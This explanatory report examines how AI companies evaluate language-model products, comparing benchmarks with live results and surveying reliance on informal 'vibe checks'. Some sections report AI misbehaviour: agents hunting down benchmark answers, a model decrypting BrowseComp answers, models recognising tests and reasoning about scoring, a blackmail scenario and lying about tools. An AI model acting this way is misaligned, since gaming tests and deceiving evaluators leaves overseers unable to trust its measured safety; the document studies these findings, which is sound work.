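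Some of the lower scores may have been fair. A reasoning model that the team used to compare runs by Claude and Gemini Pro described Claude as decisive and Gemini as wordier and more likely to ask questions, but Gemini also sometimes invented data structures. The hundreds of small passes and failures made it hard to tell whether a model was worse or just behaved differently.

Zapier added tests in which the agent runs to completion in a synthetic copy of a customer's accounts. A run can take up to an hour, and an LLM judge then grades it against criteria written for that case. Zapier makes the final decision using A/B tests, for example by sending 5% of traffic to the new model.

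Wilinski and Balocco give no scores or live results, and "stronger" was the team's opinion, so their story doesn't show that customers would have preferred the models that failed. It is still a believable account of how a test built from one model's runs favours that model, and Zapier had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of its own tests.

### Cursor's comparison with live experiments

Cursor has come closest to directly comparing offline scores with results in production. Its staff noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cursor's use of Claude. They built their own benchmark, CursorBench, from their engineers' daily work. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces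 finished code back to the request that led to it. The pairs of request and code are cleaned up and used as tasks.

The requests are short and vague. One consists of an error report and the word "fix". In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task description has 390 characters and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. On the public benchmarks Cursor uses for comparison, median descriptions range from 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and median solutions change 7 to 10 lines.

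In March 2026 Cursor published a post about its "hybrid online-offline eval process". *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (Heloir Yan, 2026) describes a chart in the post that compares models' benchmark rankings with live measures of developers' experience. Rankings on CursorBench agreed with the live measures more closely than rankings on public benchmarks did.

This is better evidence than Replit's or Zapier's because it involves several models measured both ways. The result is also unsurprising, because CursorBench tests models inside Cursor's own software on the kind of request its users make. But the models come from different companies and vary widely in ability, so close agreement between offline and online results wouldn't show that CursorBench scores can identify the better of two similar versions. Outsiders also can't check the result because the tasks are private. *When You Measure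 a Model's Coding Ability* finds this complaint in several reviews of the company's claims.

Some of the agreement may also come from how Cursor builds its tests. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) explains that Cursor runs A/B tests between versions of its model and uses the results to design better offline tests. This is a good way to improve a benchmark, but a benchmark adjusted to fit past live results will naturally agree with them. Cursor can find out whether it predicts new results only by testing it on the next model.

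Cursor has a commercial interest in the rankings because it sells its own model, Composer. These are the top four models on CursorBench in its technical report, with their scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark that Cursor ran in the same software:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 |
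| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 |

Across all ten models in Cursor's report, scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of about 0.84, but the benchmarks rank the three models below GPT-5.4 in opposite orders. The gaps are small enough that chance may explain some of the reversal. Because both tests are offline, the reversal also doesn't show which is closer to users' experience.

Composer 2 ranks second on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, and fifth on the public one. CursorBench tasks come mostly from Cursor's internal code. Robinson says that Cursor keeps this code out of the training data, but the company chose Composer's base model partly by how well candidates predicted it, and tracked the same measure during training. Composer may be very good at what Cursor's users need, or it may just suit Cursor's code unusually well. A live experiment with outside customers could distinguish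 between these explanations.

### Top benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top two scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

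*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had introduced the tasks a month earlier. The tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, require a model to gather context and use tools. In that round Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, then the leaders, both averaged 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166. The two models were therefore about equal on both the benchmarks and the graded work, but only the graded work showed how far both fell short of a human employee.

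A single overall score can also hide what each model is good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind on software. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 realistic tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, but found it bad at software engineering. Because a model can lead on a broad set of tasks and still be weak at one kind, a law firm can't assume that a model's results in graphic design apply to contracts.

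Epoch's study is good evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects. The graders were unusually careful, but this was still an offline evaluation, because Epoch chose the tasks in advance and graded the finished work. It can't show whether live users would give up halfway, ask for changes or decide that a cheaper model was good enough.

The same is true of the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Human evaluators judged whether hypothetical clients would accept the work.

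### When developers tune models toward the test

A benchmark becomes less informative once developers know that customers will judge them by it. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare this to coaching a pupil for the SAT, the American university entrance test. Practice on similar questions raises the score more than it raises the ability the score used to indicate. Last year's relationship between the benchmark and live results may therefore not hold for this year's models.

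Sometimes a benchmark's answers leak into the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after it found that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory, according to Cursor's report. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* adds that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified but 45.9% on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and attributes the drop to cleaner tests. But the designers of SWE-bench Pro also made its tasks harder, so cleaner tests can't be the whole explanation.

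Agents can also find answers during the test. Robinson describes agents that searched a project's history for the finished solution, or looked online for copies of a public benchmark that exposed the answers. Cursor now removes the history before a run and limits which websites an agent can reach. These precautions make the score more trustworthy but the test less realistic, because engineers routinely use the project history and the internet.

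A private test prevents most leaks, but a company can still gradually fit its product to the test by trying many sets of instructions and keeping the one that scores highest.

### When users move on

Test sets can quickly become outdated. Tasks in the third version of CursorBench involve changing more than twice as many files and lines of code as those in the first, and developers have also begun asking agents to monitor experiments and analyse data. Cursor refreshes the tasks every two to three months, and Robinson suggests replacing a test once several models score around 90%.

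It is hard to establish whether offline scores predict results in production, because the data take a long time to collect. A company that releases a version every quarter needs more than a year to get offline and production results for five versions, and by then it may have replaced the test several times. Scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable unless staff rerun the old versions on the new test. Keeping some tasks from one test to the next would help. If a company never changes its test, the scores gradually become less meaningful, which *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026) compares to a half-life.

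Results can also change while the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied how often several GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI was also updating ChatGPT's instructions during this period, so users' behaviour can't explain all of the variation. A forecast that is accurate at release may therefore become inaccurate within weeks.

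### When models recognise the test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They gave GPT-5.2 full records of its own earlier conversations and test runs and asked it to sort them. It recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the runs from each of six groups of tests, including maths questions and coding tasks, and mistook only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the chatbot's abilities or getting help with school assignments.

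A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about being tested while taking it. The researchers had software search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it believed someone was testing its behaviour. They found such signs in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, which check whether a model will secretly work against its developers. The figure was 0.018% in real conversations and zero in the maths and coding tests.

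They also looked for reasoning about how the answer would be checked or scored, which they call metagaming. It appeared in 62% of the scheming tests and 29% of runs on SWE-bench, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

Recognising a test needn't change the result, since a model that knows it is taking a maths exam still has to solve the problem. Recognition matters more when the test concerns honesty or restraint. Steve summarises an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in a scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail, while its internal activity indicated that it recognised the scenario as fake. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The suppression could have had other effects too, but the result suggests that the original test made the model look safer than it was.

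Recognising a test can also distort a model's capability score. On 2 of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, found the source code and decrypted the answers.

Steve doubts that either finding matters much for an ordinary business product, and he seems right, since the shop's agent is unlikely to plan around a refund test. A more practical worry is that invented customers write tidier messages than real ones. Training has a similar problem. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano explains that Cursor makes its training environments as much like a user's computer as it can, because the model can sometimes tell when one is fake.

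### Forecasts from real conversations

Tests built from recent private conversations reduce all these problems. Developers can't look up the answers, and the requests reflect current use and look real because real users wrote them. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays recorded ChatGPT conversations through a new model. GPT-5.2 classed the resulting conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, almost the same rate as for real conversations.

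Because OpenAI can run the same graders after launch, the method also yields forecasts that people can check. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised the forecasts after the model's release because they had improved the simulation, but nobody on the team had yet looked at the live results. Four examples, as rates per 100,000 answers, show how much the accuracy varied:

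| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, as the simulation had predicted. But calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times as common as predicted.

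The simulation was better than older tests at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict any change. But nobody knows before a launch which rates will change that much, and over all 27 cases the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

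Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates across three releases. Like a correlation across very different models, this is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are more than a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 (on a logarithmic scale) for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

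The correlation between the simulation's forecasts of the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and the actual changes was only about 0.4. Excluding calculator hacking raises it to about 0.7, but this favours the simulation, because calculator hacking was its worst miss. On the statistical score the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change. However, its error was smaller than that baseline's for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least half, the group a company most wants to know about.

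Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers found this by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its live rates but often didn't. If the simulation had matched the live product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix the simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

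OpenAI forecast only how often the model would misbehave, not whether people would find it useful or keep using it. The same GPT-5-based graders judged both the simulated and the real answers. If they missed some kind of lie, they would have missed it in both sets, and the forecast would still have looked accurate.

### What the recorded conversations leave out

OpenAI's sample leaves out users who don't let the company use their data, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and everyone who reaches the models through other companies' products. People may well use temporary chats for the medical or legal questions they least want on record, and they usually share contracts as attachments. OpenAI checked its forecasts against live conversations with the same exclusions, so it did not test how accurate they are for the conversations left out.

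Removing personal details protects users but slightly changes the task, because the simulated model receives the conversation without identifying details that the live model had. The simulation also produces only the next answer, so it can't show a user becoming more upset over the next ten messages. In early trials, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Old conversations can't show how people will use features added later, such as a new tool in ChatGPT. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures will inevitably appear only after release, and proposes using reasoning models to look for them in users' responses.

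Agents are especially difficult to replay because their next action depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real files and websites could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues experimented with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a detector shown a real and a simulated session wrongly chose the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the project's code and examples of past tool responses, among other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

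### Testing with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats anonymously. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 faults in those answers with the rates in live use.

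The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and the correlation was 0.65. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but often not to choose between models. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would show less of a given fault, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from OpenAI's recent conversations had an average error of 1.75-fold, compared with 2.44-fold for predictions from WildChat in the same study.

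WildChat's age explains some of the difference. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages. In 3%, the user only said hello. For six faults that mostly concern agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. People who accept free access in exchange for publishing their chats probably also avoid subjects they would discuss in private.

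Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four laboratories by how often an OpenAI model found something wrong with their answers to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models also ranked by Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). But Petri is an offline test too, so the agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches what users experience. The laboratories have the live data that could settle this, but they don't share it with one another.

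## How common informal judgement is among AI companies

Most companies that build products on language models seem to use informal judgement at some point, but only a minority seem to use nothing else. More precise estimates are hard to give because few studies have asked about informal judgement directly. Many studies instead give a figure for "human evaluation", which can cover anything from a lawyer's careful review to ten minutes of trying out a chatbot.

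### Which human judgements are informal

An employee at the shop who checks 20 refunds a day against the returns policy is doing human review. A consumer lawyer who reads the agent's explanations of customers' legal rights is doing expert review, and a customer who clicks thumbs-down is giving user feedback. Only the product manager, who types in a few messages and decides that the agent feels ready, is clearly doing a vibe check.

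These categories can overlap. If the lawyer chats with the agent for an hour and comes away with a good impression, that is an expert's vibe check, much like the spot checks by OpenAI's experienced staff. A survey could fairly count it as expert review, but readers would not know how informal it was.

### What 19 product builders described

The most direct evidence comes from van der Maden and colleagues, who interviewed 19 product builders for 45 to 60 minutes each between February and May 2025. Six worked at organisations with at most 50 people, and seven at organisations with more than 500.

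Twelve of the 19 participants described starting with vibe checks. One called them "irreplaceable", and another said that the most important evaluation was "just individual designer vibing". But 17 participants collected user feedback, 15 worked with experts and 13 tried automated tests. So at least ten of the twelve who started with vibe checks also collected user feedback, and at least six also tried automated tests. At most two participants could have relied on impressions alone, since the other 17 collected user feedback.

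The automated tests were often fairly weak. Several teams looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a comprehensive benchmark suite on its product, and only three used LLM judges. A team could therefore be among the 13 and still make most of its decisions by informal judgement.

The true number who used vibe checks may be higher than twelve. The interviewers let people describe their own methods, and someone who had casually tried the product might not have thought it worth mentioning. Some participants were also a little apologetic about their methods, which one called "not at all scientific".

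It isn't always clear what counts as informal judgement. One participant, who was building a creative-writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, recorded the results in a huge spreadsheet and scored them out of ten. The participant described this as based on vibes, although it is close to an offline evaluation with a single human grader.

### Results that don't show what to fix

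Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning their results into improvements, a problem Van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. When ordinary software fails a test, the failure often points to the code that needs repair. But a product built on a language model has many parts that affect one another, so its makers may have no idea which one to change after a low score.

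Informal judgement is sometimes too vague for a team to know what to change. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team hadn't noticed this and accepted the criticism, but it could have responded by changing the chatbot's tone, persona, reply length or the way the conversation unfolded.

Other results are precise but hard to trace to a cause. One participant described failures that came from a combination of six components. With two versions of each, there are 64 possible combinations. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one component at a time, which would take only six comparisons. That is a sensible place to start, but it can miss a fault that disappears only when two components change together.

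They also recommend that, before building each component, the team write down how it is most likely to fail, how anyone would notice, and what they could adjust. A written log of changes and their effects helps too, and one team reported that it saved them weeks. The evidence for these suggestions is weak because they come from teams that felt they had succeeded, with no comparison group.

Some companies had not decided what they would do about a bad result. One participant asked whether the company would withdraw its product if the product scored badly, and got no answer. Another described colleagues who learned of a problem late in development and launched anyway. Both companies would have benefited from agreeing beforehand on a score that would stop a launch, as OpenAI does with its safety evaluations, but not from better diagnosis.

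The gap alone is not a reason to prefer informal judgement, because a comment such as "It feels patronising" is at least as hard to act on as a score of 4.6 out of ten.

### Manual testing at Microsoft in 2024

Companies were relying heavily on manual testing before these interviews. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied Microsoft teams that were adding language models to products. They interviewed 26 people, then emailed a survey to 12,878. Of the 332 responses, 182 were to the section on language models. Fewer than 3% of recipients responded, so the survey may have attracted people who found the subject especially frustrating.

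In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported that manual testing was common but laborious, 46.5% that metrics were chosen ad hoc, and 36.3% that evaluation was missing or inconsistent. Almost half (49.7%) saw a significant disparity between offline and online metrics.

Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures. They write that the Microsoft teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. But 76.6% is a share of respondents, not of effort, and 36.3% is the share who saw a lack of proper evaluation. The original figures make Microsoft look considerably better organised than their version does.

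Laborious manual testing isn't necessarily informal. A tester who spends two days working through a checklist by hand would probably call the work laborious too.

### Teams that have no benchmark

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study of agents that already had real users. Fifteen of the teams had no benchmark, by which the researchers mean a curated set of tasks with expected outputs.

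Three quarters of these teams (15 of 20) relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live product. A company that runs A/B tests isn't judging by impressions, even if it has never written a test task. But Pan and colleagues report these methods together, so it is unclear how many of the 15 ran A/B tests and how many mostly listened to complaints. One of the 20 teams used no automated methods and adjusted its agent by hand for each client in response to feedback.

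Pan and colleagues also ran a survey, and they report that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". The survey had 306 respondents, of whom 86 worked on an agent in production or a pilot. Only 31 of those 86 answered the question about evaluation, which was in an optional second part. Of the 31, 74% used human methods, 52% used model-based methods and 42% used fixed rules. If the 31 were a random sample, the true share using human methods could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 88%.

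The word "primarily" is stronger than the question supports. Respondents could tick every method they used, so someone who ticked expert review would count towards the 74% even if they relied almost entirely on automated checks. Of the 16 respondents who used model-based checks, 12 also used human checks.

The survey can't show how common vibe checks are, because it didn't offer them as an answer. The human methods it listed were expert review, checking citations by hand, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming. The 52% that Pan and colleagues report for LLM judges also covers other methods, such as asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

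The question was about methods "integrated into your system", which could include checks during everyday use. In one case study, an agent recommends how to deal with a technical fault and an engineer decides whether to follow the recommendation. This protects the company from bad recommendations, but the company won't learn how good the agent is unless someone records how often engineers reject its recommendations.

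### Companies with little besides impressions

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, come closer to measuring how many companies rely on informal judgement alone. They invited 50 companies connected with a startup accelerator to take a survey in December 2025 and January 2026, and 27 did. Each company chose the description that best matched its evaluation methods:

| Evaluation methods | Companies | Share |
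|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 7 | 25.9% |
| A few "golden samples", inspected by hand | 9 | 33.3% |
| Structured test sets with automated evaluation | 3 | 11.1% |
| A/B tests that feed back into development | 6 | 22.2% |

(The published figures leave two companies unaccounted for.)

A company with no explicit criteria probably relies on impressions or user complaints. Companies with golden samples are harder to classify. They look at the same examples each time, which makes versions easier to compare, but they may still judge the answers by feel. The share of companies relying mainly on informal judgement is therefore about 26% if those with golden samples are not counted as informal, and 59% if they are.

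Even the 26% is very uncertain, since with only 27 companies the plausible range is roughly 11% to 46%. Eight of the 27 were still testing a concept or running an internal pilot, and a company with no customers has less need for a formal test.

Seventeen companies (63%) reported low confidence that each update was an improvement, seven reported high confidence and two reported none. As published, the answers combine confidence with a reason for it: high confidence is paired with having an established evaluation system, and low confidence with lacking a reliable one. If respondents saw that wording, a founder who was confident because they trusted their own taste had no suitable answer. The survey therefore can't show that better evaluation makes companies more confident. It also can't show whether the updates were improvements. Lu and colleagues use the 63% to argue for automated evaluation,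 which their framework provides.

The answers about staffing are easier to interpret. At 19 of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task, while only five had dedicated testers. The other three relied entirely on user feedback after release.

### How many companies evaluate at all

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a much larger survey, with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025. LangChain sells evaluation software and advertises it directly below the results. The survey found that 52.4% of organisations ran offline evaluations and 37.3% ran online ones, while 29.5% did no evaluation. Among organisations with agents in production, 22.8% did none.

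Hardly anyone would give an agent to customers without trying it first, so most of that 22.8% were probably relying on impressions. The figure is close to the 26% of companies without explicit criteria in the *AlphaEval* survey. This gives both figures slight support, but the surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Among organisations that ran evaluations, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used LLM judges. Here, too, "human review" could mean review with or without written criteria.

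Formal evaluation seems to be spreading. In the previous year's survey, LangChain's *State of AI Agents*, 39.8% of respondents mentioned offline evaluation and 32.5% mentioned online evaluation. In the newer survey, a year later, offline evaluation was up by about 13 points and online evaluation by about 5, although some of the change may come from differences in who answered. The newer survey also found that 62% of organisations could inspect an agent's individual steps and tool calls. This should help with the results-actionability gap, because staff can often see where a run first went wrong.

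LangChain sells evaluation tools, so it benefits if evaluation looks normal, but also if many companies appear to be falling behind. Its commercial interest therefore doesn't bias its figures in one obvious direction. The survey's audience may matter more, because people who follow LangChain are probably more likely than other developers to have evaluation software already.

### Companies that test but keep human approval

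Companies with formal tests don't necessarily rely on them for the final decision. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 140 readers and panel members of the technology site VentureBeat. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 42% expected to keep human approval of production changes for the foreseeable future, compared with 20% in July.

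It is unlikely that so many companies changed their minds in a month. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools went from 31% to 59% over the same month, which is just as implausible. The two surveys had separate groups of self-selected respondents, and the simplest explanation is that different kinds of companies answered. Plumb shows that willingness to do without human approval also fell among people who make the final purchasing decisions, so a change in their share of the sample can't explain the whole drop. But the two surveys' respondents could differ in many other ways.

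The August survey also found that 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen at least one AI system pass its internal tests and then fail in front of a customer during the past year. This is less damning than it sounds, because a small risk per update adds up over a year. If a company ships 18 updates a year, and each has a 5% chance of passing the tests and then causing such a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the year is about 60%.

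Human approval isn't necessarily informal judgement. The survey counts a change as approved by a human whether an engineer studied the test results before approving it or only glanced at the change and found nothing odd.

### What the figures support together

The results are easier to compare when sorted by the kind of judgement they measure:

| Kind of judgement | Most relevant figures |
|---|---|
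| Human checking of any kind | 74% of 31 deployed agents (Pan and colleagues); 59.8% of organisations that evaluate (LangChain) |
| Expert review | 15 of 19 product builders (van der Maden and colleagues) |
| User feedback | 17 of 19 product builders (van der Maden and colleagues); the only form of testing at 3 of 27 startups (Lu and colleagues) |
| Unstructured impressions | 12 of 19 product builders (van der Maden and colleagues); probably the main method at 7 to 16 of 27 startups (Lu and colleagues) |

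None of these samples represents AI companies in general, and they are probably biased in different directions. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks and acknowledge that they may have missed teams that had abandoned formal evaluation. Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached real users, and a team with very poor testing may never get that far. Both samples probably make the industry look more careful than it is. The *AlphaEval* survey probably has the opposite bias, because the startups in it are likely to have fewer tests than a bank or a hospital would.

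LangChain's large sample keeps the random error on its 52.4% under three points, but doesn't correct for who chose to answer. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology and 49% at organisations with fewer than 100 people. Several could also have worked at the same company.

I estimate from this evidence that perhaps a quarter of companies building on language models have no systematic evaluation, though the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Many more use vibe checks alongside tests, experts or user feedback. One could claim that most companies rely on vibes alone only by counting startups that inspect a fixed set of examples by hand and assuming that other companies resemble these startups.

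### The laboratories that train the models

We can learn very little about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind from these studies. The Microsoft study and the study by Van der Maden and colleagues were both about products. Pan and colleagues included some large technology companies with AI research laboratories, but they kept the teams anonymous and asked about agents, not about the release of new models.

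Most of what is known about AI companies' use of informal judgement comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, describes vibe checks as one of several steps in its release process. The companies also publish long lists of test results alongside their major models, so they don't rely on impressions alone.

But outsiders can't tell from a published score how much it counted in the decision to release a model. They would need to know how often companies held back a model that had passed its tests because it made a bad impression, and how often they released one despite a tester's doubts because its scores were good. Companies occasionally describe one such case, usually after something has gone wrong, but a few cases aren't enough to show how often this happens.

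A laboratory may also evaluate its main models differently from the smaller tools its staff build. QCon AI's *Agent Evals Your Whole Org Can Write and Keep Running* (2026) is the abstract of a talk that Emrick Donadei, an engineer on Google DeepMind's infrastructure team, is due to give on 15 December. Donadei, who evaluates agents professionally, writes that evaluating one even once is hard and that "almost nobody has the patience for it". This is one engineer's remark, and it isn't specifically about DeepMind. But a laboratory could easily spend weeks testing its next model while its engineers try out their own agents once and start using them.

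## What informal judgement can and cannot detect

Suppose an engineer at the shop spends 20 minutes with a new version of the refund agent, asks for a refund on a broken kettle, tries again in bad Spanish, and tells the team that the agent is fine but colder than it used to be. The engineer has good evidence that these replies were cold, but weaker evidence that the old version was warmer, because that comparison relies on memory. The engineer has also seen perhaps a dozen conversations, which is too few to show that the agent is fine across thousands.

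### What people do in a vibe check

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about how they try out AI models. Nearly all were technical people who had answered posts on sites such as X and Reddit, and 92% used AI tools every day. In this group, 82% had vibe-tested a model, which is unsurprising because the survey's definition covered any judgement people formed using their own prompts, deliberately or not.

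Most respondents (74%) typically try tasks from their own work, and 65% compare different models' answers. Some probe for weaknesses, for example by giving vague instructions (45%). Only 39% run the same prompt again, so the rest may be judging a model by one unusually good or bad reply. Half (51%) improvise their prompts, and just 10% have a consistent set. When people who improvise compare this month's model with last month's, they have probably given the two models different prompts, which could also explain a difference in the answers.

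Of those who answered the question, 86% had at some point come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores. However, a single such experience was enough to answer yes, and when respondents rated how closely their impressions usually match the scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6. The survey can't show whether the impression or the score was right when the two disagreed.

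The researchers then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They found that people adapt both the prompts and the criteria to themselves. One reviewer, for instance, wanted a concept explained through cooking for a non-technical audience, and judged the answers by how clear and familiar they felt. Itzhak and colleagues chose the reports for variety, so the collection can't show how common any habit is. (They used two language models to help sort the reports, and had picked those models by vibe-testing them.)

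### When personal prompts and criteria change the winner

To test whether this personal element matters, Itzhak and colleagues invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. They took short programming problems from public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one in each user's voice. As a control, they also made neutral rewordings that contained nothing about the user.

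Two models then answered every version. A correct answer beat an incorrect one, and otherwise LLM judges decided which answer that particular user would prefer. These are the shares of comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won against its older GPT-4o:

| Invented user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personal rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
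| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

The original problems were the same for everyone, so only the criteria can explain why the beginner's judges nearly always chose GPT-4o and the advanced developer's chose GPT-5.1. When the prompts changed but the beginner's criteria stayed the same, the beginner's judges went from choosing GPT-5.1 9% of the time to 94%. A likely reason is that GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution unless the prompt hints that the person wants more, and benchmark questions lack the hint that a beginner's own message contains.

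Most of these comparisons were between two correct answers. When the researchers declared a tie whenever both models solved the problem, 93% of the comparisons on the original problems were ties. A company that only cares whether the code works would see little difference between the models.

Personal prompts hardly affected the beginner's choice between two sizes of the Qwen3 model. GPT-5.1 wrote the personal prompts and served as a judge, although it was also one of the models being compared. In the main experiment, personal prompts raised its share against a small open model from 3% to 77% for the beginner. The rise was smaller, from 4% to 40%, when Qwen3 wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was not a judge. The reversal between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o still occurred when GPT-5.1 was removed as a judge.

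Six graduate students checked some of the judges' choices. They agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but they saw only eight comparisons with personal prompts, a part the researchers call inconclusive. So there is no good human evidence yet for the judges' choices with personal prompts, which produced the reversals. The experiment also covered only single answers to coding problems. It provides decent evidence that the best model can depend on who is asking and how, but it can't show how often this happens with real people, or whether a vibe check would lead them to the right model.

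### From casual prompts to a measurement

Vibe checks range from a few idle questions to something that is nearly a formal test:

| What the tester does | What the result can support |
|---|---|
| Types whatever comes to mind | "This reply was bad" |
| Tries the same personal prompts on each version | A rough comparison, if the tester remembers the old answers |
| Saves every answer and gives it a mark | How this person rates the versions |
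| Writes down the criteria, hides which version is which, and asks others to mark too | How people like these rate the versions, with a margin of error |

The third row includes the designer in van der Maden and colleagues' study who scored a creative-writing assistant in a spreadsheet. The designer asked whether each reply would sound like a real person if spoken aloud, and whether it matched the character "that I can hear in my head".

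An impression becomes a measurement when the tester chooses the inputs and the scoring method before seeing the answers, and records every result, including the dull ones. The scores can still be based on a person's feeling. Anyone can then repeat the test and see how much the result varies. The designer did most of this, but it isn't clear whether an answer that got an 8 on Monday would have got an 8 the following week. Scoring the same answers again in shuffled order would show that.

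Even stable marks have a margin of error. Suppose two prompts average 7.4 and 6.9 over 20 characters, and the gap between their marks has a standard deviation of 1.5 across characters. The standard error of the average gap is 1.5 ÷ √20, or 0.34. The half-point lead therefore has a margin of error of about 0.7 either way and could easily be due to chance.

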